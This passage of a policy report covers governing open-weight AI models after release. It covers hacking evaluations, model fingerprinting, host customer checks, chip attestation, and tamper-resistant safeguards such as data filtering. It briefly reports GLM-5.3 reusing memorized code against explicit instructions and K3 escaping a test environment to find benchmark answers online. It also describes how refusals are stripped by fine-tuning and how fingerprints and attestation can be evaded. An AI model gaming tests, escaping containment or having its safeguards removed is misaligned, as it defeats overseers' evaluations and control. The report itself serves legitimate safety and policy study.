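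One success in ten attempts is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Even a 10% rate could be enough for a patient attacker, because 20 independent attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^20). A real network might not allow 20 attempts, though. The simulation had no active defenders or defensive software, did not penalise actions that would set off an alarm, and was built with a route to the target. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

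For the comparison with American models, the testers switched off those models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, which a member of the public cannot do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so an anonymous attacker might get more help from K3 than from a stronger closed model that refuses. The Decoder suggests that Claude's refusals may also explain K3's low scores, since a model distilled from Claude would have seen few answers about advanced hacking. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit a lack of training on hacking.

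The institutes called their results preliminary. The way K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run, so they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. Nobody outside Moonshot could yet fine-tune the model. AISI recommends full-access audits of open-weight models, in which testers fine-tune the model to find the worst it can do. Until testers do this with K3, the July scores are best read as a minimum for what a skilled holder could do with it.

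### Conflicting tests and the decisions they inform

Later tests of other open-weight models were less reassuring. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems at hacking, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's longer estimate for the same model. On one task, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, almost matching Mythos at 14%. But the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 multi-stage attacks, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate test that was not identical.

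Irregular also hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model had used code memorized during training in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Cutting off its internet access does not remove that advantage, and the model repeatedly reproduced memorized code even when Irregular explicitly told it not to. A high score on familiar code may therefore overstate how well a model would find flaws in software it has never seen.

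A Security, an Israeli firm, avoided this problem by generating new web applications with planted flaws and some realistic defences, such as firewalls and limits on repeated requests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models tested. It cost $0.81 per flaw, against at least $9.54 for the closed models, though these figures left out part of the work. The test included no Anthropic model, and A Security's system of four agents directed the attacks. The results are good evidence that open-weight models can be cheap and effective at finding flaws in web applications, but they provide little evidence about longer attacks on whole networks.

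Results also go out of date quickly. By November, Moonshot's latest model was only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important hacking benchmark, according to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major release, according to a Chinese translation of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published the model. Three days is enough for automated tests but probably not for a full-access audit, so a longer assessment would have to follow the first.

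Testing a model early enough can change its release. In August, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. The company used the time for more testing and stronger safeguards. A government that tests a model after publication can no longer delay its release, but can tell software makers and hospitals which repairs have become urgent.

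### Download counts, configuration files and fingerprints

Download counts are the easiest way to follow a model's spread. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* cites a CAISI finding that downloads of DeepSeek's models on sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000% in well under a year from January 2025. That is good evidence of growing interest, but it cannot be converted into a number of users, because a cloud system may download the same files every time it starts a server, and a company may download them once and copy them to a thousand machines.

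Tracing a model that has been released under another name requires examining the derivative itself. On 17 March 2026 the Japanese internet company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, which has about 700 billion weights. The government programme GENIAC paid for some of the computing. Rakuten said it had built on a model from the open-source community, according to Mynavi News' *楽天、GENIACプロジェクトの一環として開発されたAIモデル「Rakuten AI 3.0」提供開始* (2026), but did not say which one.

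Users found out within hours. Some became suspicious when the model included China's position in an answer about islands that Japan and China both claim. Others found DeepSeek V3 named in the configuration file, a short text file that tells software what kind of model to build before it loads the weights. DeepSeek's licence allows this use but requires anyone who redistributes the model to include a copyright notice. Rakuten added the notice only after users pointed out that it was missing, according to the Chinese-language World Journal. Other national models are also built on Chinese ones. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Alibaba's Qwen is the base for Singapore's Sea-Lion and for another GENIAC model, from the laboratory Abeja.

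A model's size can also reveal its origin. In September the Saudi company HUMAIN presented its M3 as a "100% Saudi Model". Readers noticed that it had 428 billion weights, 23 billion of them active for each token, the same as M3 from the Chinese developer MiniMax. Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026) recounts that the man who had announced the model then acknowledged the connection. Both discoveries depended on what the companies chose to publish. A company that offered a derivative only as a service and kept its size secret would leave neither clue. A company that published the files could still change the name in the configuration and supply its own loading code.

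Model fingerprints are harder to fake. One method treats the weights of two models as long lists of numbers, a and b, and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the lists are identical apart from scale and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned model scores close to 1 against its original. Two unrelated random lists of a million numbers would typically score within about 0.001 of zero, so a chance match is very unlikely.

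Someone determined to hide a model's origin can defeat this simple comparison by reordering the model's internal units, which changes the order of the weights but not the model's answers. Better methods compare features that survive reordering. A developer can also train its model to give an unusual reply to a secret prompt, then check whether a rival's service gives the same reply. This doesn't require access to the rival's weights, but further training may erase the reply. Comparing weights would not catch a model trained from scratch on another model's answers. AISI says such techniques can be circumvented with some effort but could still be useful, like fingerprints in a criminal investigation. It thinks the main obstacle is getting download sites to adopt them. A site such as Hugging Face could compare each upload with a few hundred widely used originals rather than with every other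 file it stores.

If researchers found a hidden backdoor in DeepSeek V3, Rakuten's users would need this information to know that their model might have it too. GENIAC could require companies to name the model they started from before it pays them. At present, people often have to ask the company to find out. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models, and requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. They still concluded that much of the use was hard to track, partly because companies can rename a model and pass it on inside other products.

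### Customer checks at hosts and cloud companies

After publication, hosts see more of how people use a model than anyone else does. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter in August had open weights, and that Chinese developers had built seven of them, according to Tom's Hardware. These figures come from a single marketplace used mainly by software developers.

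A company that runs a model for paying customers receives each request, so it can look for signs of an attack and suspend the customer. A cloud company that rents out whole servers knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, but usually not what runs on them. Before selling to a customer, either company can verify identity documents and payment details, find out who owns the customer's business, search sanctions lists, and ask what a large order is for. Banks already do much of this under the name "know your customer".

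In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office a year later without completing the rule. The November 2026 chip rule encourages similar checks at foreign data centres, but only for customers using far more chips than are needed to run one copy of K3.

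K3's licence requires larger hosts to enter into agreements, which create another record, but Moonshot keeps it. The Indian Express's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* explains that the licence exempts companies that only pass requests to other hosts and companies that build the model into a particular product. Moonshot may therefore know about a host but not about the apps that depend on it, and the US government has no automatic access to information about either.

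People can get past customer checks with false identities or shell companies. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers from American closed models. If they could get past companies with strong reasons to stop them, a criminal can probably open an account at a small host.

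Automatic detection has a different weakness. Suppose a host has a million customers, of whom 100 are planning attacks, and its software flags 90% of the attackers and 1% of everyone else. The software would flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people, so more than 99% of the flagged accounts would be harmless. A host could reasonably use such a list to decide whom to question, but not whom to report to the police.

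### Attestation in chips

Chip attestation could in principle let outsiders check what happens inside a data centre without relying on its owner's word. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. On request, the chip uses the key to sign a record of its current firmware and settings, and the person who requested it checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. Nvidia's H100 already has this feature, mainly to assure customers that a cloud company cannot read their data. Together with a similar feature in the server's main processor, it can also confirm which software is running.

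Gomes wants to use such features to govern open-weight models instead of restricting their release. Chips would log training runs, limit the computing power available to jobs without attestation, and help detect sanctions evasion by confirming their location. Gomes draws on FlexHEG, a design for a tamper-resistant device that attaches to an AI chip and enforces agreed rules. Gomes also suggests an international body comparable to the nuclear inspectorate.

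Some of these ideas are closer to use than others. Manufacturers already sell chips that can prove their identity and firmware. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that could help data-centre operators confirm where their chips are. A chip that detects and stops a forbidden training run without revealing the customer's data is still a research goal.

A server's owner can also defeat existing attestation. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract the keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign their attestation records. With those keys, they could forge the records and undermine Nvidia's system as well. The attack requires physical access, so most customers who rent a server remotely could not carry it out, but an owner who wants to hide what the server is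 doing could.

People who already own chips can refuse new firmware and keep running K3 for years. Huawei's chips would carry such controls only if Beijing wanted them. Attestation is therefore most promising as a condition of export licences for large data centres, or as a way for governments to check an agreement on training. It would not reveal what someone does with a few older chips.

### Reporting harm

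An early example of harm came from South Korea, where an attacker broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions over several days in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacker may have used the model without holding its weights, because DeepSeek also sells access through its own service. In that case DeepSeek could close the attacker's account, whereas it has no way to disable a private copy.

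Laws on reporting AI incidents mostly place the duty on developers. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But the developer of an open-weight model often does not know that an incident has happened, because requests to the model do not pass through its servers. The victim is more likely to know. The EU's main cybersecurity directive requires important companies to give an early warning of a significant attack within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, but they are not specifically required to say whether the attacker used AI or which model.

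Adding that question would take little effort, though many victims could not answer it. AI-written code has no reliable mark of its origin, so investigators may need the attacker's server, logs or tools to identify the model. The Center for a New American Security also proposes that companies share information on AI threats through a dedicated centre, and that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, issue alerts. One bank could then learn from an attack on another before anyone had identified the model.

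Identifying the model used in an attack would not show how much harm the model caused, since an attacker without DeepSeek might have used something else. Better evidence would be groups attempting attacks they previously lacked the skill for, or a rise in one type of attack soon after the release of a model that is good at it. Systematic reports from victims are the most likely way to fill the evidence gap that the NTIA found in 2024.

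### Privacy and the places monitoring cannot reach

If a host checked identities and kept requests, its records would be more useful to investigators, but also to thieves and repressive governments. People ask AI models about their health, their legal problems and their employers' secrets. A host such as Fireworks, which promises to keep no customer data, could still scan requests as they pass through, but after an attack it would have nothing to give the police. A host could reduce the conflict between privacy and investigation by keeping only flagged requests, deleting them after a fixed period and requiring a court order before handing them over.

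Gomes's more fundamental objection is that restrictions without a supervised alternative may push people towards private hardware, foreign hosts and smuggled chips, where nobody can observe them. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Further evidence comes from a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom said their organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

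Both examples are about bans, so they are weaker evidence against monitoring that leaves access open. The employees in the survey were also using public services, whose operators could still see them. A business is unlikely to buy dozens of AI chips to avoid showing a host its company registration. Attackers, the customers monitoring is meant to find, have a stronger reason to leave. They still lose money and speed by moving, but they will lose less as smaller models catch up with K3.

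Gomes expects more people to keep using services that can be monitored if governments combine monitored cloud services with subsidised access. Keeping checks light should also help. Most people have little reason to leave a host that asks for documents only when a customer rents dozens of chips or repeatedly requests working attacks. However, such a host will miss an attacker who stays below those thresholds.

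## Safeguards trained into the weights

Someone who runs a model on private hardware avoids a host's checks but is still limited by what the weights can do. So some developers try to make the weights less useful to attackers before publishing them.

### What a downloaded file keeps

A closed model's identity checks and filters are separate programs on the developer's servers, so they do not come with downloaded weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, and AISI thinks this is useful against accidents and unskilled misuse, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter.

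Safeguards that change a model's weights are copied along with the model. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, keep dangerous material out of its training data, or train it in ways meant to make later changes harder. Anyone who has the weights can try to reverse these safeguards by fine-tuning. The model's tamper resistance depends on how many examples they must collect, how much computing power the training takes, and how much skill they need to avoid damaging the model.

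The skill needed to remove a safeguard provides limited protection, because one skilled person can do the work and upload the result for everyone else to download. A safeguard in published weights therefore has to withstand the most capable person willing to share a modified copy. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have appeared since its release in August 2025. They count thousands of such versions of open-weight models on Hugging Face.

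Refusals are the easiest safeguard to remove. A developer creates them by training the model on dangerous requests and rewarding it for declining, but the knowledge needed to answer stays in the weights. OpenAI's researchers brought gpt-oss's refusal rate close to zero with one extra stage of training, without lowering its scores on general tests. The research organisation FAR.AI reported in November 2026 that a recent open-weight model's refusals were also easy to undo.

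### Training a model to resist changes

A more ambitious approach tries to disrupt the dangerous ability itself. A model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers called activations. Circuit breaking trains the model so that dangerous text produces activations unrelated to the original ones, while harmless text produces the same activations as before. If this works, the model can no longer process the dangerous subject coherently. Developers can combine circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, in which they disturb the activations to provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well despite the disturbance.

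These methods work reasonably well against someone who only types requests, but they are much weaker against fine-tuning. AISI says that fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can undo current methods in minutes. Researchers from AISI, Oxford and the non-profit EleutherAI found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when they fine-tuned a model on ordinary Wikipedia text. A law firm that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents might therefore remove the safeguard accidentally.

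### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that never learns dangerous material is harder to corrupt. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens, and varied only the training data. Some models were trained on unfiltered data, and others on data from which the researchers had removed text related to biological threats.

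Their filter had two stages. The first kept any document with fewer than two words from a list of suspicious terms, which was more than 90% of the total. The second used a small language model to judge the remaining documents and discard the dangerous ones, and needed less than 1% of the computing used to train the main model. The researchers also tried a cruder version that discarded everything the word list flagged. In the final phase of training, the cruder version removed 9.4% of documents and the two-stage version removed 5%, so the small model had cleared nearly half of the flagged documents.

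The researchers measured the result with a public multiple-choice test of biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a second version, they had the model judge each answer separately so that it could not compare them. On this version the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on general tests barely fell.

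The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by earlier methods. Fine-tuning them on Wikipedia did not restore the missing knowledge either.

This is the best evidence that a safeguard can survive publication, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip per hour. It used only about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. The experiment does not show how much more training would restore the knowledge. Collecting more text might be harder than paying for the computing, since the researchers had a ready-made set of about 24,000 documents and trained on it twice. The models were also far smaller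 than K3, and a larger model might learn more from the fragments that a filter misses.

O'Brien and colleagues tried adding false information to the training data, using another AI system to rewrite the dangerous documents with errors. This brought no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong text about biology helped the models guess the right answers.

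### Supplying the missing knowledge at run time

A holder may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of training it back into the weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Circuit breaking prevented this because it disrupts how a model processes the subject, wherever the text comes from. Combining it with filtering therefore protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and a supplied document together.

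O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right document could read it without a model's help. This argument is weaker for a novice, who might find a paper and not understand it. Their test doesn't settle the point, because they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary. To guide someone through months of laboratory work, a model would have to combine many sources and identify mistakes. A model not trained on virology might do this badly even with access to good sources.

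Newer models can also look for missing information themselves. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 escaped from a restricted test environment in August 2026 and found a benchmark's answers online. Filtering therefore works best on knowledge that is hard to find online or takes years of study to apply.

### OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss

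A developer deciding whether to publish also needs to estimate how dangerous attackers could make its model. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make the larger of its two versions as dangerous as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who could improve gpt-oss but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. For biology they gave it a web browser and specialist data, and for hacking they gave it 264 practice challenges.

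The training helped considerably in biology. On long-answer questions about creating biological threats, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it roughly matched o3 on average.

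The model barely improved at hacking. Any gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and every version failed on all the simulated networks unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures came from problems that had little to do with security, such as misjudging how long commands would take, using tools badly, or giving up on promising approaches too early.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either area. In biology, "High" means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. OpenAI also found that other open-weight models already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. It released gpt-oss.

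This kind of test is much more informative than counting refusals, because it measures what a skilled attacker could get from the weights. But it can miss abilities attackers find later. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly simple tools and small training sets, and did not train the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. People will also keep building better tools for a published model, so a result from before release becomes less reliable each year.

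Petropoulos and colleagues object that comparing a model with those already available sets a moving target, and that OpenAI judged its own model without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of small steps could take open-weight models to a dangerous level without any one release looking like a large increase. A fixed limit would prevent this, but a developer that respected it might have to stop publishing while its competitors continued.

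OpenAI's researchers also found that reducing biology data had little effect. They roughly halved several kinds of biology text in gpt-oss's training data, yet it did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut. This is consistent with Deep Ignorance, because a model can learn a great deal from half the text on a subject. The comparison is much less controlled than the one in Deep Ignorance, since the two OpenAI models also differed in other ways, but it suggests that a developer has to remove nearly all the relevant text to get much benefit.

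### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model and for a different danger. The model, K3.1 Pro, is K3 with much additional training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a summary of the announcement, reports that Moonshot saw the model get steadily better at exploiting software flaws as this training grew. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

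Moonshot then compared the filtered model with a similar version trained without the removal. Its internal benchmark uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of its own choosing. Constantin and IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* give these scores:

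| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3 | 33.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

When AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported the figures, nobody outside Moonshot had verified them. If they are right, filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because success on the third attempt counts the same as success on the first.

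Moonshot released the weights on 5 November, even though the independent testing company Artificial Analysis had already found K3.1 Pro better at cybersecurity than any other open-weight model, according to Colville. The model refused none of Artificial Analysis's questions on safety grounds, so an attacker who downloads it has no need to fine-tune it before asking for help. An attacker could still fine-tune it to try to restore what Moonshot removed. Moonshot's two scores do not show how hard that would be, because no attacker had fine-tuned either model.

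Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, the company said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is a rather weak limit on danger, because a closed model's developer can refuse requests and suspend attackers. Moonshot's standard also allows open-weight models to reach any level of capability, as long as closed models reach it first.

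### Whether general skill brings the ability back

Moonshot concluded that better general coding data had also made K3.1 Pro better at hacking. Colville infers that filtering slows the growth of hacking ability but does not stop it while general coding skill keeps improving. This is plausible because much of hacking is ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code, testing a guess about how it behaves, and correcting mistakes. The gpt-oss test also supports the inference, since most of that model's failures at hacking came from giving up too soon or using tools badly, which a developer could fix without any security data.

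The Kimi case cannot prove the point, however. K3.1 Pro started from K3's weights and so inherited whatever K3 had learned about security. Moonshot's filter may also have missed some material. To separate these explanations, a developer would have to train a large model from scratch without security material and test how well it could hack, which would be very expensive.

Filtering training data should work better in biology, because a model has to learn or look up how a particular virus behaves and cannot work it out from general principles. A government that wants developers to filter would therefore do better to start with biology, even though the more capable open-weight models have so far attracted attention mainly for hacking.

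### What filtering costs defenders

Defenders need many of the skills that filtering removes. A programmer has to find a flaw before repairing it, and may write a working attack to prove that it is serious. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that people rarely review. If the removed material would also have taught K3.1 Pro to find flaws, the filter made the model less useful for this work. The internal benchmark does not measure that loss, because it counts only successful attacks.

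Developers may be able to limit the damage. Ding and Anderson report that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot combine weaker offensive abilities with better defensive ones. A model can repair a known flaw, for example, without building a working attack. Finding unknown flaws is harder to separate from attacking, because an attacker can use the same discovery.

How much filtering harms defenders also depends on which other models they can use. A large bank may get verified access to a closed model that still has these skills, while a small hospital may have to rely on an open-weight one. An attacker can choose whichever model is best, and on Moonshot's own benchmark DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat the filtered K3.1 Pro. If only one developer filters, defenders who have chosen its model go without these skills while attackers use another model. Filtering is more useful if every leading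 open-weight developer does it, which depends on what they would gain by agreeing.

Removing knowledge from a model probably hinders legitimate users less in biology, because few people need that knowledge and those who do usually have it already. A vaccine laboratory could give a filtered model its own papers and still get useful help. An attacker could supply papers in the same way, but a developer that used circuit breaking to prevent this would also make the model less useful to the laboratory.

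## Engagement with developers, hosts and supplier governments

Filtering, testing and delay work better when the leading developers do them together. This takes engagement, which means using agreements, inducements or shared standards to change what developers, hosts or governments do. An agreement is likely to last only if its members gain from keeping it and someone would notice if they broke it.

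In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published a joint statement by experts with differing views on open models. They thought the conflict between supporters and critics was fading and that governments had more choices than open or closed. At the time, the strongest open-weight models came from Meta, so an agreement among a few American companies would have covered much of the supply, but an agreement today would achieve little without Chinese developers.

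### Tiered release

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, proposes that developers release each model only as openly as the evidence about its safety allows. Government testing bodies such as AISI would first work with specialists in biology, chemistry and infrastructure to decide which threats to test for, how to run the tests, and what results would be too dangerous. The developer would then have to show that its model stays within those limits. AISI has developed a format for this called a safety case, which combines a precise claim, the evidence for it and an argument connecting the two. For example, a developer might claim that a novice with a fine-tuned copy of its model gets no further towards making a pathogen than a novice with a search engine.

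The results would determine who gets access:

| Result | Access |
|---|---|
| Below the danger thresholds | Anyone can download the weights |
| Above a threshold, but with clear scientific benefits | Vetted researchers can download the weights, or use the model in a sandbox that keeps the weights from them |
| Too dangerous for any of these | No release |

Özcan and colleagues give no numerical thresholds and do not name a body that would make the final decision. The testing bodies would write the standards, but the developer would still decide whether to publish unless a law required otherwise.

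Vetted downloads are the weakest part of the plan because a single careless or dishonest researcher can make the weights public. They are modelled on medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which only approved researchers can use. Meta tried something similar in February 2023, when it gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, but someone posted them publicly about a week later. A sandbox avoids this danger because the weights stay on the operator's computers, but it gives researchers less freedom to change the model.

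Developers would get a clear standard to point to if something went wrong, but they might lose users to competitors that ignored it. In May 2025 Anthropic added protections to its closed model Claude Opus 4 because it might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The same month, DeepSeek published an updated version of R1, which the Centre for Future Generations says scored higher than Opus 4 on general ability. Those scores did not measure help with weapons, so R1 may still have been less dangerous, but there was no common standard to settle the question.

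Breaches would also be hard to catch in time. Anyone could test published weights and find that a model exceeded a threshold, but by then people would have copies. A developer that skipped the tests might never be caught if its model happened to stay under the threshold, because skipping a test leaves no trace in the weights.

### An antitrust safe harbour in exchange for open models

The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, proposes a more concrete reward for developers in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Because American antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to coordinate, the leading American laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a legal exemption that would let them cooperate against threats such as distillation. The institute supports the exemption on the condition that any laboratory using it publishes capable open-weight versions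 of its models on a predictable schedule, once each version has passed an independent risk evaluation.

The laboratories would gain most from being able to warn one another. Moonshot reportedly began distilling Google's and Meta's models after Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences. If those companies could share details of suspicious accounts, distillers blocked by one would be less likely to move on to another. The public would get regular releases of American open-weight models, which businesses could plan around. American companies now publish such models irregularly, which the Manhattan Institute considers a main reason why developers choose Chinese ones.

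The institute's case for American alternatives rests partly on the popularity of Chinese models, which accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. It also rests on security. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get around its refusals, while the American models it tested complied with 8%. Attackers could also take control of software agents built on DeepSeek's models about 12 times as often as those built on the American models. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive in China, such as Tibet, that had nothing to do with the task.

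These are good reasons for a hospital to prefer an American model. The CrowdStrike result could be an accidental effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, and the institute acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state. But a severe software flaw puts a hospital at risk whether or not anyone intended the flaw.

Safer American open-weight models would affect misuse much less. A criminal group would not give up K3.1 Pro just because an American company had published something safer, and a model's resistance to trick questions matters little to someone who can fine-tune it. The American models would also have to be good enough to win users from the best Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and hard for competitors to exploit. The institute admits that the range of models meeting all three conditions may be narrow. It may be very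 narrow when the risk is hacking, because a model that programs as well as K3.1 Pro would probably also be good at breaking into computers.

A missed release would be easy to spot, and Congress could make the exemption depend on keeping to the schedule, which gives the proposal a penalty that tiered release lacks. A laboratory is more likely to break the terms by publishing a deliberately weak model on time, so the law would need to define "capable", perhaps as scoring within a set distance of the laboratory's best model. Officials would also have to make sure that competitors used the exemption only for security and not to fix prices.

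### What hosts refuse and remove

Hosts already make choices about what they offer. According to the Centre for Future Generations, Hugging Face works with the security company Protect AI to scan uploaded models, and the scans have found vulnerabilities in thousands of them. The scans look for backdoors and for files that attack the computer that loads them. Scanning protects people who download a model, but it doesn't protect others from what those people do with it.

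Download sites sometimes remove models because of what they can do. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on an offensive internet forum, but people had already copied it. In 2025 Civitai, a site for image models, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. That July the news site 404 Media found that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face also holds thousands of language models modified to stop them refusing requests, so it either has no rule against such models or does not enforce it consistently.

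Paid hosts can do more because they run the model. Their terms usually forbid illegal uses, and they can filter requests or alter the model. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the company had changed DeepSeek's R1 to remove harmful side effects before offering it to customers. He also said Microsoft did not let employees use DeepSeek's own app.

An agreement among paid hosts would be fairly easy to enforce, because an inspector could open an account, ask for a working attack on a test network and check the response. Hosts might join to reassure corporate customers or to reduce their liability if a customer did harm. Existing contracts could also help. Moonshot's licence already requires large hosts to sign an agreement, and Alibaba has begun seeking a share of outside hosts' revenue from its latest models, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight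 Models?* (Webster, 2026). These contracts are about money, but a developer could add terms requiring hosts to check customers or report attacks.

Agreements with hosts would mostly affect people who lack the skill to run a large model themselves, because anyone else can still download the weights and rent a server.

### China's interests as the main supplier

Webster thinks Beijing has allowed open releases because the benefits still seem greater than the risks. Open models have shown that China is close to the frontier, attracted investors and talent to its startups, and put pressure on expensive American competitors. He doubts that fear of dissidents would end this policy, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely. Officials would be more likely to change their minds after a cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model, or proof that a model could help someone create a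 dangerous pathogen. Either could damage China's reputation, and Webster compares the likely recriminations to those over Covid.

He also points out that Chinese developers follow American ones by about six months, so officials may expect any new danger to appear in an American model first, which would give them time to stop the next Chinese release. This depends on China learning about the danger, which gives the United States a reason to share what it knows about incidents at its own laboratories. It would work less well for a danger that nobody recognised within six months.

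Chinese legal scholars have proposed their own form of tiered release. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a plan that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented in May at a meeting held by China's highest court. Developers would only have to register ordinary open models. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology central to national security would generally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to forbid publication of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Applied strictly, a ban on models that can help find such flaws would cover most good programming models.

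The main difference from the European proposal is that the state would decide what developers could publish. China's draft export controls, published in October, include part of this idea. Homeland Security Newswire reports that China's standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models. If developers in other countries adopted these rules, they would share a format for recording what a model had been tested for and which model it was derived from.

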